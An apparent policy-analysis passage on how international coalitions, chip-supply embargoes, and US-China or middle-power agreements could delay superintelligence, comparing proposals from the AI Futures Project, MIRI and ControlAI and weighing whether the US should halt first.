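One way to test whether a coalition needs a member is to leave that member out and see what Chinese developers could get from it. The table starts with a permanent halt and embargo by a coalition of the chip suppliers and the United Kingdom, without China. It uses the earlier calculation for a milestone 36 months away.

| Country that stays out | What it would offer | How soon | Delay to the milestone |
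|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 4.0 to 8.3 years |
| United States | The leading developers, who would not stop | Immediately | None |
| Taiwan | Advanced processors | Months | 2.2 to 3.8 years |
| Netherlands | EUV machines | About 2030 | 2.8 to 4.7 years |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Months | 3.0 to 5.5 years |
| Japan | Coatings, parts and chipmaking machines | Months to years | 3.0 to 5.5 years |
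| United Kingdom | A refuge for American researchers | Months | Usually still 4.0 to 8.3 years |

These effects are rough guesses. The Taiwan row assumes no embargo. The Netherlands row allows about three years to install EUV machines and get a factory working. For South Korea and Japan, the assumption is that China's compute grows by 50 percent a year instead of 15. Britain would matter more if the researchers who moved there brought both model weights and a lot of compute.

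The table also assumes that Washington would let a supplier stay out, which it probably would not. American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* points out. Washington has also used diplomatic pressure to persuade the Netherlands to stop exporting ASML's best machines to China despite the company's objections, according to CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026). It has asked European governments to control the parts inside those machines too. Many of the parts come from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, so Germany also belongs on the list of suppliers. The European Union would thus contribute more by joining an embargo than by stopping its own AI developers.

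The suppliers still have a commercial interest in China despite the pressure on them. Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again the next year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft*. Most Chinese chip factories can still legally buy ASML's older machines and Tokyo Electron's etching and deposition tools, though a bill called the MATCH Act would ban such sales to all of China. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* describes a dispute just a week earlier, in which the US commerce secretary told ASML that one of its top machines might have reached China and the company denied it. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in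 key win* (2026) reports that the partners are not entirely happy with the MATCH Act.

Countries can also profit by leaving an embargo. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains why Washington needed partners after it restricted equipment sales to China in October 2022. China alone would probably have needed decades to replace the American tools, but with American firms out of the Chinese market, Dutch and Japanese firms might have found it profitable to develop replacements. A larger coalition would face the same problem, since the only country still selling to China could charge very high prices.

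China is harder to replace than any of the suppliers, because only an agreement that included it could aim for a decade.

### Two plans led by the United States and China

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A, the plan in *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan's ten-year delay to superintelligence strictly needs only the US and Chinese governments. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the scenario, explains that every company able to design or make advanced AI chips is in the United States, China or a country that depends on one of them. The two governments could therefore order chip factories to supply only licensed customers. Other countries would join later as observers with little say. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres, access to AI models and a share of the wealth from AI.

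Plan A's ten-year delay applies only to superintelligence, and earlier milestones arrive much sooner. Both governments set the same ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. From the early 2030s, companies train better models under that ceiling, and in the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Those models then work on making superintelligence safe, inside data centres designed to keep them from escaping.

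Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why China might agree: its leaders also fear losing control of AI, and they are behind, so an enforced tie would improve their position. The equipment for each country to check the other's data centres might take one or two years to prepare. The agreement would also have to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, since arms-control treaties often break down. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after barely two years.

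Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A avoids the hardest part of the bargaining. The plan attracts China by offering access to American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, all of which Washington would probably refuse to give. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspection can't solve this, because the two countries disagree about who should lead as well as about who might cheat.

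Another objection, from a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, is that China might sign the agreement and still keep a secret project. In the scenario, cheating isn't worth it because such a project has less than a 10 percent chance of winning, but the reader pointed out that the agreement would slow the United States whether or not the project succeeded. This is a real danger, although the agreement would also slow nearly all of China's own AI development.

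MIRI's draft agreement would also be led by the United States and China, but its reach would be wider. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others with significant power or influence over AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on outsiders, though they would not have to enforce it themselves. If sanctions failed, the agreement would recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

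In *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025), MIRI argues that a coalition would be enough if it included the countries with large numbers of advanced chips, even if other countries stayed out. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would deny outsiders AI chips and chipmaking machines, and would ban imports of outsiders' AI services. Researchers who moved to an outside country to continue forbidden work would risk arrest. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence.

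MIRI's historical examples support only part of this. It cites North Korea and Iran to show how the world can respond to countries that seek dangerous technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and MIRI believes a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, so the agreement would depend on sabotage or force when sanctions failed. That might work against a small country with a few data centres, but using it against China, which has nuclear weapons, could start a war far worse than most of the harms a halt is meant to prevent. This kind of enforcement therefore requires China to be one of the enforcers.

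MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that such rivals could cooperate because others have done so in wartime. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. But those governments could see an enemy army. Washington and Beijing don't yet agree that superintelligence threatens them both, and each might hope to control it first. MIRI acknowledges the objection that the threat is unclear, but expects the threat to become clearer with time.

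### Starting with the middle powers

Other proposals could begin without the United States or China. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, from researchers linked to the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a coalition of countries too weak to win an AI race. Its members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and importing AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed limits on AI research, every member would raise its penalties at the same time, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In an extreme case, members could claim a right of self-defence. As the coalition grew, each superpower would gain from joining it against the other.

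The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. By rough 2025 figures, the European Union and the United Kingdom have about 21 percent of output but only 6 percent of the population. Adding India would meet both thresholds. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, the countries with the most power over chips, could not bring the agreement into effect by themselves, because together they have only about 7 percent of output and less than 3 percent of the population.

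Those four could still do the most damage to American AI development. If they stopped supplying the United States, American compute might grow by only 15 percent a year. If methods still improved threefold a year, a milestone 18 months away would then take about three years. That delay of about 18 months is longer than the AI Futures Project expects from a US-only halt. The real effect would be smaller, because American factories also make some advanced processors and memory.

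But all four depend heavily on the United States for their defence, and Washington could press them one at a time until one of them gave in. It could also withhold AI, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. *Challenges to Chokepoints* notes that nobody has tested how far middle powers can turn control of a supply chain into influence over a superpower. The Dutch government restricted ASML's sales at Washington's request, which suggests that the influence runs mostly the other way.

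ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* goes further by proposing a treaty that would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If governments came to believe that, the treaty would be much easier to negotiate. But *Local detours on a narrow path* doubts that the proposal would work in China, because it relies on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states function. Middle powers may be most useful if they prepare the rules and chip controls in advance, so that these are already in place when an American-Chinese agreement starts.

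### Threatening to restrict China's trade

China might also join because staying out would be too damaging. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to secure a deal that binds both countries. The obvious targets would be chips, rented compute and chipmaking machines, and a wider threat could cover ordinary trade.

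The threat may be too weak if only the United States acts. Strict enforcement of American chip controls would slow Chinese research by 29 percent, by the earlier estimate, and a government that saw a chance to lead in AI might accept that. An embargo by every supplier would hurt much more, and China could avoid it by joining the halt. The chip suppliers may therefore help a halt more by threatening an embargo than by imposing one, but only if Beijing believes that they would carry out the threat and that they would lift the restrictions after a deal.

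China can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that Chinese trade was partly rerouted around American tariffs. Advanced chips are harder to reroute than consumer goods because few factories make them, although smugglers have moved many of them.

A threat would also disrupt a fragile trade truce. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China extended the truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by two months (The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods*, 2026). They also agreed there to the AI incident channel (KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*). Just before the summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The incident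 channel fits that forecast and doesn't limit either country's AI development.

### Whether stopping first helps

Some supporters of a global halt want the United States to stop before China agrees, while others think this would ruin the negotiations. The case for going first is that talk has achieved little. The Center for American Progress argued before the September summit that key groups may not engage with pacing until the American or Chinese government treats it as a priority, or at least a possibility. A US halt would answer the Chinese complaint that Americans only want others to slow down, and it would keep frontier AI from becoming more dangerous during the talks.

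The United States would also keep its main advantage, its lead in compute, if it stopped. If it also kept buying chips, as in Gan's model, it could restart faster than before, and that threat would give Beijing a reason to settle.

The opposing case is that a halt would weaken China's reason to sign, which, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that it is losing. China would close the gap a little more each month, and Beijing could simply prolong the talks. In the earlier example, China would be level after a year, and an enforced tie would then offer it much less. Advocates of this view compare a halt to giving up weapons before the arms-control treaty is signed.

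Several American writers want more pressure on China first. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith on AI safety unless Washington applies maximum pressure through export controls. Mark Beall, in an article for Townhall (2026), says the first American-Chinese AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, produced nothing because the United States had no leverage, and that it has some now. But he thinks many Chinese officials, though they complain about export controls, understand that a dangerous AI from a company in either country would threaten both.

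Earlier arms control includes examples of both cases. The Soviet Union stopped its nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but the United States kept testing and the Soviet Union resumed in early 1987. President Nixon unilaterally gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Stopping first can therefore help produce a treaty, but it doesn't ensure that the other side will comply.

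The two approaches conflict less if the halt has conditions. The US could stop for six months, keep its chip controls, and announce that it would resume unless China had accepted inspections by then. In the example, the US would still be three months ahead when it restarted, and it would have shown that it was willing to stop. Lifland's proposal is similar, and adds strategies to slow China down if the talks fail. A halt with no end date and looser chip controls would give up much more of the US lead. But a short halt would give China an incentive to wait out the deadline, unless the suppliers had already agreed on the embargo that would follow.
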